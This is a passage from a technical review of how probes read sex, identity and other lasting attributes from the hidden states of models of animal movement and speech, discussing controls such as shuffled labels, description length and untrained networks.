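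Pimentel and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind selectivity. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which uses prompts to extract properties from a language model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, and the paper argues that the representation itself may contain information that helps.

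This second objection is persuasive, but it makes the control more useful when the subjects are animals. If a probe can learn random labels for flies and apply them to new frames, the hidden state must contain information that distinguishes individual flies. The control therefore tests for information that could produce a false result for sex. In the idealised calculation above, the probe would score about 98 per cent with either real or random labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

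*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to grouped data. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a language model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

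When applied to flies instead of positions, the first control suits sex, which is the same in all of a fly's frames. The second cannot test sex, because shuffling a fly's identical labels changes nothing. It would suit a behaviour that comes and goes, such as courtship, because it tests whether the probe can tell a fly's courting frames from its other frames.

High selectivity doesn't establish which property a probe has found. A hidden state that contained only a blurred measure of body length could give good scores for sex and poor ones for random labels, since no single length threshold can reproduce an arbitrary division of the flies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the probed property.

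### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

A probe that memorises may be as accurate as one that has found a simple rule, but it needs more examples or more weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score this difference by how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both of them then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K classes, the total length is

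L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where p_i is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. A label costs little if the probe already gave it a high probability, so the code is short when a few examples reveal the rule. In the second version, variational coding, Alice also sends the probe's weights and pays for the precision they require. A rule that needs a large, exact probe then costs more.

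Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random tags. On ELMo's input layer, where every word has a fixed vector, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent). The variational code length, however, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. On the first recurrent layer, the code lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. Accuracy was misleading in eight of the ten probe settings for the input layer, where it was higher for the random tags, whereas the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

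Measuring code length does not remove the need to hold out individuals. Suppose Alice sends the sex of the fly in each of 20,000 frames, in random order, with 1,000 frames per fly. If the network encodes only identity, a probe that memorises each fly's sex needs about one bit when a fly first appears and very little afterwards. The code shrinks from 20,000 bits to perhaps a few hundred, which looks like evidence of a strong rule.

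Alice can avoid this problem by sending one label per fly. Without compression, the labels for 20 flies take 20 bits. If she sends the first four uncompressed and the probe then gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9 for each of the other 16, those 16 labels take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 6.4 bits. A network that encodes only identity would save nothing on average, because the first flies' labels would not help the probe predict the next fly's sex. The total depends on which flies come first, so the researcher should average it over many orders.

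### Untrained networks

A probe may also succeed because the property was already easy to read from the input and the network preserved it. To check, researchers run the same data through a network with the same architecture and random weights. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained recurrent layer, and a probe still identified the part of speech of 96.3 per cent of words, against 96.6 per cent for ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov found 95.7 per cent for a version of ELMo with random recurrent layers and 97.8 per cent for the trained first layer. The code lengths differed more clearly, at 273 kilobits for the random version and 209 for the trained layer.

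*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, but it had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper lists similar false findings in AI research, where several common methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

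Its test compares the trained network's score, T_obs, with the scores of B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are just enough to get below 0.05. The same formula works for shuffled labels, with B as the number of shuffles.

In the first experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's hidden states. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. In the second, which tested parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The third used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors at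 the input already gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to 0.38 after the vectors passed through randomised layers, but the trained model's later layers did significantly better than the randomised ones.

The sentiment result shows that beating chance was not evidence of learning in this case. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The paper exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them, which fairly describes the 2016 maps of flies and writers.

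The choice of randomised network matters too. The paper suggests several alternatives to full randomisation, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the hidden state. Rotation would be useless for the kind of linear probe described here. If the probe's weights rotate with the hidden state, the predictions and the penalty λ‖w‖² don't change, so the score stays the same. Rotation would be a sensible control for a claim about a single unit.

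For the flies, an untrained recurrent network would be an especially useful comparison. Its hidden units randomly mix the current input with the recent past, and with update gates near 0.5, it forgets almost everything within ten frames, or a third of a second. It could pass on body length, which is present in every frame, but would retain little about how often a fly had courted over the past minute. If a probe identified sex equally well from the trained and untrained networks, training would not be needed to explain the result. The hidden states of both networks should be processed in the same way. Averaging them over a whole recording before fitting the probe would give the probe long-term information that the untrained network does not retain.

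A trained network could still beat an untrained one just by averaging out the tracker's errors in body length. Its probe would also succeed on new flies, beat a probe trained on shuffled labels and produce a short code. To rule this out, the researcher has to measure body length and test whether the hidden state improves on predictions of sex from body length alone.

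## Strain, sex and identity in models of animal movement

The 2016 study relied on one video of 20 flies. Since then, biologists have published recordings of many more animals, labeled with each animal's strain, sex or identity. Researchers can use these labels to test models trained without them. Models often score well on these tests, but a high score can come from body size or from conditions particular to one recording.

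### The MABe22 benchmark

*MABe22* (Sun, Marks and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings of mice, beetles and flies with 72 tasks for testing models of behaviour (8 for mice, 14 for beetles and 50 for flies). Researchers train a model without the task labels, then fit linear probes to the vector of 128 numbers (256 for flies) that it outputs for each frame. The score is F1 for categories and mean squared error for quantities such as the time of day.

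Sex is one of the 50 fly tasks. Others concern a fly's genetic line, a mutation that causes blindness, and whether males and females grew up together. Many of the rest involve identifying which neurons the experimenters had activated with light or heat, and six concern behaviours such as chasing. The mouse tasks include strain but not sex, because all the mice are male. The beetle tasks concern the other insect in the chamber, the time since the trial began and what the beetle is doing, none of which is a lasting property of the beetle.

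Scores for mouse strain depended heavily on the input. Models given video reached an F1 between 0.98 and 1.00, while the best model given only tracked body points reached 0.72. If the two strains are equally common and F1 is calculated for one of them, a model that always named that strain would score 0.67. Sun and colleagues think the models given tracked points did worse because the points omit visual features. The near-perfect video scores may therefore reflect how the mice looked more than how they moved.

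Correct strain predictions may also reflect differences between recordings. Each recording shows three male mice of a single strain over four days. The benchmark takes one-minute clips from about 12 such recordings and splits the clips at random between training and test sets. Most test clips therefore probably show mice that also appear in training clips, so a model can predict the strain correctly by recognising the trio or something about its arena.

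In a public competition, a transformer called T-Perceiver scored 0.982 on identifying the sex of flies, but its training included labels for some of the tasks, so its score does not clearly show what a model can learn without labels. Another entry, T-GPT, learned only to predict the coordinates of body points in neighbouring frames and scored 0.873.

Recording conditions are less of a concern for sex than for mouse strain, because some groups had five males and five females in the same dish. Body size is a greater concern, because T-GPT trained on stretches of only 50 frames, or a third of a second.

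### Predicting movement from what a fly senses

Eyjolfsdottir and Branson used an enlarged version of the fly data, with 150 videos of 1,400 flies. The videos contain 72 million fly frames, counting each fly in each frame separately, which is 120 times as many as in the 2016 video.

Their transformer treats each fly as a separate agent. In every frame it receives:

- the distance to the nearest other fly in each of 72 directions
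- the height of the arena's domed ceiling above each of 19 points on the fly's body
- 95 distances between parts of its body and parts of other flies' bodies, which register only when the flies are close enough to touch
- its current posture and its previous movement

It then predicts how far the fly will move forwards and sideways, how much it will turn, and how its posture will change. For whole-body and wing movements, it gives probabilities for 25 bins, as the 2016 network did. It predicts other changes in posture as single numbers. The model has ten layers, and its window of 512 frames covers 3.4 seconds at the benchmark's 150 frames per second.

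To find out what the model had learned, the researchers fitted linear probes to the 2,048 numbers in its sixth layer. When comparing different versions of the model, they scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe whose answers are unrelated to the labels scores about 0, even if nearly all the labels are the same.

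The 32 per cent drop with world coordinates and the smaller drop with a window of 64 frames, or 0.4 seconds, come from these comparisons. But the researchers trained all the versions on males from 47 videos and tested the probes only on courting males. The results therefore concern differences such as which neurons were active in a male, and don't show whether body-centred inputs or a long window help a model encode sex.

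The same experiments provide more evidence that a model can encode an attribute even when it predicts behavior poorly. A version that predicted every movement as a single number generated flies that mostly stood still, even when real flies walked through them. Yet probes for fly type did slightly better on its hidden states than on the main model's.

For the full benchmark, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson trained the main model on flies of both sexes. It beat the earlier entries in every task category, with up to three times their F1 on expert-labelled behaviours. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson caution that their model had more unlabelled training data than its competitors. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the body-centred design alone. Retraining an earlier method on the same recordings would show how much the extra data contributed.

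### Whether the model was given the fly's sex

The paper does not list sex among the model's inputs, and the researchers used the sex labels only to fit and test the probes. A probe identified females in test data with more than 80 per cent accuracy, so the model encoded something that differs between the sexes.

Its inputs, however, contain clues to body size. The posture data include distances in millimetres, such as how far each leg tip is from the body, which are generally greater in a larger fly. The inputs also include ceiling heights. Near the edge of the arena the ceiling falls by 3.5 mm over a horizontal distance of 9.2 mm, so when a fly faces straight up or down the slope, the difference in ceiling height between its head and tail is 38 per cent of its length. A model could estimate size from either clue, and size is a clue to sex because females are larger.

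### Simulations that start from a real fly

The researchers also tested whether the model keeps simulating the same type of fly it was prompted with. They gave it 512 frames of a real fly's movements and let it generate the next 512. The probe classified the simulated fly in each frame, and the majority label became the label for the whole simulation. If a label covered between 40 and 60 per cent of the frames, they counted the result as mixed.

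They did this for females, blind flies, flies from lines associated with courtship, and flies from one genetic line. The probe usually gave the simulated fly the same label as the real one. When the labels differed, the probe also tended to be less accurate on the prompt, which suggests that the prompt was atypical of its group.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe score that the model uses what it encodes, because the simulated movements depend on the hidden states. The researchers also noticed that simulated males and females behaved very differently. But because of how they ran the simulation, the labels could match for other reasons.

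The program that draws the simulated fly uses six lengths measured from the real fly, including those of the thorax, abdomen and wings, and stores them under that fly's identity. A simulation that starts from a female therefore keeps a female's body, however she moves. The program calculates the model's next inputs from that body, so a probe that relied on size would keep labelling her female. Replacing the stored lengths with a male's after the prompt would show how much of the result depends on size.

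Part of the real prompt also stays in the model's window until the simulation ends. After 100 simulated frames, 412 of the 512 frames in the window are still real. If the probe read hidden states computed during the simulation, it could have been detecting the real fly. The prompts also came from recordings the model was trained on. A stronger test would use new flies and classify only what the model generates after the prompt has left its window.

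### Three seconds of a rat's movement

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Representing Short-Term Movement to Reveal Animal Identity and Learning Progress*, tested identity in rats that ran in a Y-shaped maze for five days, with three or four sessions a day of about ten minutes each. Six rats earned rewards for visiting the maze's arms in a set order. Another eight learned which arms were most likely to hold a reward.

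The TRAIL model receives the positions of a rat's nose, neck and body over three seconds, together with the layout of the maze. At 11 frames per second, that is 33 frames and 198 coordinates. A transformer reduces them to a summary of 16 numbers. The model is trained, with equal weight, to reconstruct the movement with the help of some additional internal vectors and to produce similar summaries for segments recorded close together in time.

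The second goal is a form of contrastive learning. In a typical session, matching segments end at most 24 seconds apart. Mismatched segments come from more distant moments in the same session or from other sessions, including sessions with the same rat. The model receives no labels identifying the rats.

The sampling still strongly rewards the model for telling both rats and sessions apart. Each training batch contains 256 segments drawn from 115 sessions, so a segment shares its session with only about two others. Around 99 per cent of the mismatched segments come from other sessions, and about five in six come from other rats.

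For the six rats, a linear probe on TRAIL's 16 numbers identified the animal 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.2 per cent for a linear probe on the raw coordinates and 16.7 per cent by chance. For the eight other rats, the probe on TRAIL's numbers scored 85.9 per cent and the probe on the raw coordinates 35.2 per cent. A version of the network trained on identity labels scored lower than TRAIL for the six rats, at 78.4 per cent. But that version was also trained on four other targets at the same time, so training on identity labels alone might score higher.

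The raw coordinates are a weak baseline because a linear probe cannot use them to calculate the length of a rat's body, which depends on the squares of the coordinates. When Zhang and colleagues gave nonlinear classifiers only the average distances from body to neck and from neck to nose, the classifiers identified the rat about 42 per cent of the time.

### Body shape, posture and path

To find out which aspects of movement reveal identity, the researchers trained separate models on two partial views of the data. For local pose, they moved and rotated every frame so that the body was always at the same point and faced the same way. For the global path, they kept only the body's position and heading. The rat was correctly identified 77.1 per cent of the time from local pose and 72.1 per cent from the global path. The global path was better for predicting the recording day and how well a rat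 had learned the task.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that local pose reveals more about individuality than the global path does. But local pose also preserves the distances between tracked points, so its advantage could come from body proportions. The global path excludes these distances, so its result is better evidence that rats move in individual ways.

TRAIL identified rats 87.1 per cent of the time when they were standing still, which is higher than its overall accuracy. A still rat shows little of its movement style, but the model could use its proportions, its habitual posture, and any slight differences in where the tracking software places the points on each animal. The model could also use the rat's location, since it receives the layout of the maze. In a closely related version, removing the layout reduced accuracy from 84.1 to 70.9 per cent.

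Accuracy was highest, at 98.0 per cent, when rats were turning from one arm into another. This is limited evidence that individual rats turn in distinctive ways, because the sample contained only 151 segments and 70 of them came from one rat. That rat was also the easiest to identify from the two body lengths. Two other rats contributed only six turns each.

### Testing identity on another day

The main results use the first 80 per cent of each session for training, the next 5 per cent for validation and the last 15 per cent for testing. This leaves about 30 seconds between the training and test data, but every test segment comes from a session that the model and probe trained on.

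The paper's appendix reports a better test, in which the model and the probe were both trained on the first three days, the probe was adjusted on the fourth, and identity was tested on the fifth. The table compares the results for the six rats. It gives balanced accuracy, which weights each rat equally, for the new day and ordinary accuracy for the familiar sessions. The classifiers that used body lengths were trained on four days instead of three.

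| Information used to identify the rat | Familiar sessions | New day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 14 measures of movement, such as speed | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| Two body lengths, best nonlinear classifier | 42.3% | 41.0% |
| BAMS, an earlier model trained without labels | 63.7% | 38.9% |
| TRAIL | 84.1% | 74.9% |

BAMS lost most of its advantage over chance, although its settings also differed between the two tests. This suggests that much of what it appeared to have learned about the rats was specific to the sessions. TRAIL lost only about nine percentage points and did better than BAMS for all six rats. The estimate is imprecise with so few animals, and the paper's 95 per cent interval for the gain over chance corresponds to an accuracy of 61 to 89 per cent.

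TRAIL therefore encodes something about each rat that lasts from one day to the next, which is stronger evidence than any result from the split within sessions. The two body lengths also last between days and explain part of this result. The gap between 41 and 75 per cent could come from individual styles of movement, finer details of posture or tracking, or favourite places in the maze. Repeating the test on a new day with only the global path would remove body proportions, and omitting the maze layout would make location harder to use.

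Identifying a mouse within one recording can be fairly easy. Using the MABe22 mouse trios, the researchers fitted a probe to the first 42 seconds of each one-minute clip and tested it on the last 18. TRAIL identified the right mouse 73.7 per cent of the time, where chance is one in three. A much simpler linear model of the same movements reached 65.3 per cent.

### Generating one rat's movement in the style of another

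Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the differences between rats visible. They trained a second network, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a movement in many small steps, guided by TRAIL's 16 numbers. They worked backwards from a real movement to the noise that would reproduce it. They then kept that noise fixed, shifted the 16 numbers towards those of another rat, and generated the movement again.

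In one example, a rat turns in the maze. When the researchers shifted the numbers towards another rat, the ratio of the nose-to-neck distance to the neck-to-body distance became more like the other rat's. The speed also peaked later and lower, as it did in the other rat. Shifting the numbers towards a later day for the same rat hardly changed the proportions, but it changed the pace of the turn.

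These examples suggest that TRAIL's 16 numbers carry information about both apparent body proportions and pace. But there are only a few examples, and the paper does not measure how consistently the changes occur. The examples also depend on the diffusion model, which learned its own associations between the numbers and the movements.

### Motion sequencing in mice

Motion sequencing, or MoSeq, is an older way to analyse movement without labels. It divides a recording into repeated units called syllables, most of them less than a second long. In its model, the animal is always in one of a limited number of hidden states, each with its own rule for predicting the next posture from recent ones. Researchers compare animals by counting how often each one uses each syllable.

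Levy and colleagues (2023) concluded that the spontaneous behaviour of mice reflects individual variation rather than estrous state, the stage of a female's reproductive cycle. Estrous state changes over a few days and identity does not, so the study usefully compares a temporary condition with a lasting attribute. Zhang and colleagues note that existing methods need between tens of seconds and several minutes of movement to identify an individual. When they applied a version of MoSeq to three-second segments from their six rats, it identified the animal correctly only 27.4 per cent of the time.

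Wahl, Karim and colleagues (2024), in *Multiparametric Assays Capture Sex- and Environment-Dependent Modifiers of Behavioral Phenotypes*, looked for sex differences in three mouse models of autism, each with a different genetic change. They recorded every mouse alone in an open arena for an hour and analysed the 41 most common syllables. The samples contained 103, 98 and 77 mice, including normal littermates.

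In all three models, males and females used some syllables at significantly different rates, after correction for the number of syllables tested. The genetic change and the type of cage the mice grew up in each had a detectable effect in only one model. Sex was the most consistent of the three influences by this measure.

The paper also reports high accuracies for classifying mice by a combination of sex, genetic type and housing, rather than by sex alone. This combination gives eight experimental groups for each model, so chance accuracy is about 12.5 per cent. In the first model, MoSeq and the other sets of tests each reached between 65 and 75 per cent on their own. Combining all 90 measurements raised accuracy to 96, 92 and 95 per cent in the three models.

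Wahl and colleagues also tested the classifier on one mouse at a time after training it on the rest. Even this test can be too lenient. The mice lived in same-sex groups of three, so the training data would still include the test mouse's cagemates, which share its sex and anything peculiar to their cage. Leaving out whole cages would avoid this.

Body size could also contribute to the syllable differences. Male mice are usually larger, so a model that represents posture in absolute units might assign the same action to different syllables in males and females.

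If the differences are behavioural, a researcher can infer a mouse's sex by counting how often it performs certain syllables over an hour-long recording. This does not show that MoSeq represents sex in its hidden state, which at any moment identifies only the current syllable.

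## Speaker identity and sex across the layers of speech models

Speech is a good test of the idea that later layers encode more abstract properties, because speech researchers have labelled recordings of thousands of people and often probe every layer of a model, which studies of animal movement rarely do. In most speech models, a speaker's identity and sex become readable in earlier layers than phones, the individual speech sounds such as the "b" in "bat". The order would be the opposite if later layers encoded more permanent properties, since a phone lasts only a fraction of a second.

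### Recurrent models that predict sound

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a gated recurrent network on 100 hours of English audiobooks. A first network turns the sound wave into one vector z for every 10 milliseconds, and the recurrent network summarises the vectors so far in a hidden state c of 256 units. The model does not predict the sound itself. It has to pick out the true vector k steps ahead from a set of candidates that includes vectors from other moments. It scores each candidate with

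f_k(z, c) = exp(zᵀ W_k c)

and training reduces the loss

−log [f_k(true z, c) / Σ f_k(candidate z, c)]

Each distance from 1 to 12 steps has its own matrix W_k. The best possible score is proportional to p(z | c)/p(z), so the hidden state should contain whatever information makes the true future more likely than a randomly chosen moment.

A linear probe on a single hidden state identified which of 251 speakers was talking with 97.4 per cent accuracy, and which of 41 phones was being spoken with 64.6 per cent. With random weights in the network, the scores were 1.9 and 27.6 per cent, so training the network greatly improved both. The probe was tested only on speakers in its training data. The recordings are audiobooks read by volunteers on their own equipment, so the probe may have identified speakers partly by their microphones.

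Some of the mismatched moments in this experiment came from other speakers, which rewards a model for encoding the speaker. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined two similar models whose mismatched moments all came from the same speaker as the correct one. Identifying the speaker cannot directly rule out any of these moments, yet a linear probe on the larger model identified which of 40 speakers was talking in 99.5 per cent of frames. Liu, Tang and Goldwater do not explain this result. The model may need information about the speaker to interpret the sound, since the same frequencies can form one vowel in a man's voice and another in a child's. Or differences between recordings may help the model reject mismatched moments, since these could come from other recordings of the same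 person.

Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, predicted the sound directly. Their network, a stack of LSTM layers, receives 80 numbers that describe the spectrum at each moment and predicts the spectrum n steps later. The loss is

Σ |x_{i+n} − y_i|

where y_i is the prediction at step i. Speech changes so smoothly that a network could predict the next step fairly well from the current one alone, so Chung and colleagues also tried predicting up to 20 steps ahead.

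They tested speaker information through verification, which means judging whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The results for a three-layer network were:

| Steps predicted ahead | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43% | 3.79% | 5.21% |
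| 5 | 3.86% | 4.29% | 4.57% |
| 20 | 4.86% | 5.00% | 6.21% |

The first layer was best for identifying speakers at all six prediction distances tested. Extra layers helped with phones when the network predicted one step ahead, cutting the error from 39.4 per cent with one layer to 36.2 per cent with four.

The speaker result is more convincing because Chung and colleagues compared only speakers of the same sex, so a network could not succeed by telling men from women. It also helps that they normalised the training spectra separately for each speaker, which removed some of the simplest differences between voices. As with the handwriting data, this step used information about identity before training began.

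### Separate variables for slow and fast information

Some models are designed to separate lasting information from brief information. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data* (Hsu, Zhang and Glass, 2017) describes an autoencoder that divides each recording into 200-millisecond segments, each about the length of a syllable. Recurrent networks summarise each segment in two vectors, z₁ and z₂, and another recurrent network reconstructs the segment from them.

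The model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each vector, and the loss penalises that distribution's distance from a reference distribution. The reference for z₁ is centred on zero in every segment of every recording, while the reference for z₂ is centred on a vector μ that training fits separately to each recording.

This means that storing constant information in z₂ adds less to the loss than storing it in z₁. Suppose all the reference distributions have a variance of 1 and a recording lasts three seconds, or 15 segments. Storing an unchanging value a in z₁ adds a²/2 to the loss for every segment, or 7.5a² in total. Storing it in z₂ adds a²/2 only once, for moving μ away from zero, because z₂ can then stay at μ without adding more. Storing information in z₂ has no such advantage when the information changes from one segment to the next.

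Training could still leave μ at zero for every recording, and then nothing would distinguish the roles of z₁ and z₂. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues added a reward for making the recording identifiable from z₂:

α · log p(recording | z₂)

where α sets the strength of the reward. This resembles time-contrastive learning, with recordings in place of segments.

Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, achieved a similar separation without the extra reward. Their model has one vector f for the whole sequence and a small vector z_t for each frame:

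p(x, z, f) = p(f) · Π p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) · p(x_t | z_t, f)

Every frame depends on f, so the model can store a constant property once in f and use the limited space in z_t for what changes. Li and Mandt point out that the reward used by Hsu and colleagues pushes two recordings apart even when they come from the same speaker, a case in which the assumption behind the reward fails.

Both teams tested speaker verification on TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each. *Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders* (2023) later reported results for another model on the same test. The table gives equal error rates, where a lower rate means that the vector contains more accessible information about the speaker.

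| Model | Slow vector | Fast vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, α = 10, 32 dimensions | 2.38% | 22.47% |
| Li and Mandt, 16 dimensions | 4.78% | 17.84% |
| *Multifactor Sequential Disentanglement via Structured Koopman Autoencoders* | 4.46% | 26.78% |

Without the extra reward, Hsu and colleagues' slow vector scored 5.06 per cent. The i-vector, an older statistical method, scored between 9.5 and 10.1 per cent. The slow vectors carry most of the speaker information, but the fast ones still do far better than guessing.

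This test is easier than the one Chung and colleagues used. Its 18,336 pairs are all possible pairs among 192 sentences from 24 men and women, so a model can often tell two speakers apart by pitch alone. Pitch is certainly part of what the slow vector encodes. When Li and Mandt combined f from a woman's recording with z_t from a man's, the result kept the man's words at a pitch close to the woman's. Their speech sequences were also only 200 milliseconds long, so f had to stay constant for a syllable rather than a whole sentence.

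The slow vector can also encode the recording conditions. Hsu and colleagues trained a model on speech with added noise, then replaced the slow vector of a noisy recording with one from a clean recording. This removed the noise without changing the words. *Scalable Factorized Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder Training* (2018) lists both the speaker and the recording channel among the things the slow vector encodes. The vector represents speakers well in TIMIT because little else stays constant within a recording in that dataset.

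### A layer-by-layer probe of Gemma-4-12B

Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed layer profile in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*. They studied Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that also accepts audio. Most such models first process sound in a separate speech network, but Gemma uses a single linear map to turn each 40 milliseconds of the sound wave into a vector, which then passes through 48 transformer layers. A probe can therefore follow the processing almost from the raw signal. Gemma's training may have included text that describes speakers, so it is a less clean case of learning without labels than the predictive coding models.

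Rahul and colleagues ran 4,620 TIMIT sentences from 462 speakers through the model without a text prompt, which could have influenced the hidden states. They fitted linear probes to the input vectors and the output of every layer. They used individual 40-millisecond frames for pitch, loudness, phones and voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating). They averaged the hidden states over each sentence for identity, sex and dialect.

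They divided the data into five parts and tested each part with a probe fitted to the other four. For every property except identity, no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, so the score for sex measures how well the probe works on new people. An identity probe can recognize only speakers from its training data, so the researchers split each speaker's ten sentences between the training and test data. Each speaker probably read all ten sentences in one sitting, in which case the identity probe could also have used the recording conditions of that session.

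The researchers also fitted a control probe to randomly shuffled labels at every layer, using the same data splits. The controls stayed near an R² of −0.06 for pitch and a macro-F1 of 0.50 for voicing, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain the high scores on the real labels.

| Property | Best layer | Best score | Layers within 5% of best | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | 3–4 | 0.24 |
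| Loudness (R²) | 5 | 0.94 | 2–7 | 0.03 |
| Speaker identity (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 3–8 | 0.4% |
| Voicing (macro-F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 2–13 | 0.62 |
| Sex (macro-F1) | 8 | 0.998 | 1–33 | 0.998 |
| Phone, out of 57 (macro-F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 8–11 | 0.08 |

Rahul and colleagues caution against treating neighbouring peaks as distinct stages. The best layers suggest a sequence from pitch to phones, but the ranges overlap. The overlap is clearest for sex, whose score peaks at layer 8 but is already within 5 per cent of that peak at layer 1, before pitch is at its most readable. The paper reports the same score of 0.998 for sex at the last layer, although the near-peak range ends at layer 33. If both figures are correct, the score must dip between layer 33 and the last layer.

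The probe's accuracy at identifying speakers falls to 1.6 per cent by layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at the last layer, close to the 0.22 per cent (1 in 462) expected by chance. Someone who knew only each speaker's sex could score 0.43 per cent by always naming the same man for men and the same woman for women. The last layer's score is therefore about what we would expect if the probe could detect a speaker's sex but nothing else about their identity.

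This does not prove that the other information is gone. The identity probe had about eight training sentences per speaker, whereas the sex probe had about 3,700 for two classes, so it could detect a much fainter signal. Sex may also be readable only because some pitch information remains. Pitch can still be partly read from single frames at the last layer, and a sentence has 77 frames on average. If the errors in different frames were independent, averaging over a sentence would make them about nine times smaller, which could easily be enough to separate most men from most women.

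Dialect, by contrast, peaks at layer 10, close to the peak for phones, with a macro-F1 of 0.25 for eight regions. That is far above the 0.035 from always naming the most common region, but only about twice what random guessing would score (about 0.12).

### Speaker and phone directions

Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, found a similar order in wav2vec 2.0, a transformer trained to tell hidden stretches of speech from false alternatives. They compared models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and tested them on those languages and Thai, with 40 speakers per language. Speaker identity was usually easiest to decode from layers 2 to 4 of 12, and phones from the middle layers. From about layers 4 to 6 onwards, a model was better at phones in the language it was trained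 on, but it had no such advantage for speakers. This suggests that the cues to a voice are much the same across languages.

These probes also used the same speakers for training and testing. In the last two layers of the French model, they did worse than probes on an untrained network, so a trained model's later layers can make a speaker harder to recognise.

Two properties can be readable from the same layer without interfering with each other. To identify the directions that distinguish speakers, Liu, Tang and Goldwater averaged the hidden states for each speaker and used principal component analysis to find where these averages varied most. They did the same for phones. In their larger contrastive model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 with their closest phone directions, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

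Some of this separation is expected by chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.1 with the closest of 40 others. Gubian and colleagues provide a better comparison, an untrained network. They removed the speaker directions from the hidden states and measured how much of the variation between phones remained. Most of the variation remained in every trained model and nearly every layer, and the trained models separated speakers from phones more cleanly than the untrained one.

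Liu, Tang and Goldwater also tested what removal does to a probe. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a hidden state z, they calculated

z′ = z − (v·z)v

Removing 40 speaker directions raised the speaker probe's error from 0.45 to 82.3 per cent but hardly changed the phone probe's error (25.2 against 25.4 per cent). Removing directions found using 251 other speakers still raised the speaker probe's error to 65.5 per cent. The model therefore uses many of the same directions to distinguish different sets of speakers, which is stronger evidence of a general representation of voices than accuracy on known speakers. This second removal was incomplete, though, because the probe still identified the speaker in a third of frames, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance.

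The separation was also less clean for sex. Two of the directions with the most variation distinguished men from women, but both also distinguished some phones from others.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater expected the directions for who is speaking and what they say to be at right angles because the two vary independently. This fits the finding that transformers learned to represent independent hidden processes separately. Gubian and colleagues tested this explanation with lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages. Tones depend on phones most in Thai and least in Mandarin, and the directions for tones and phones were also furthest from right angles in Thai and closest in Mandarin. The study covered only three languages, but the same may apply to animals. Sex and body size are correlated in flies, so a network may well encode them in overlapping directions, and removing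 one could remove much of the other.

### Why layer profiles disagree

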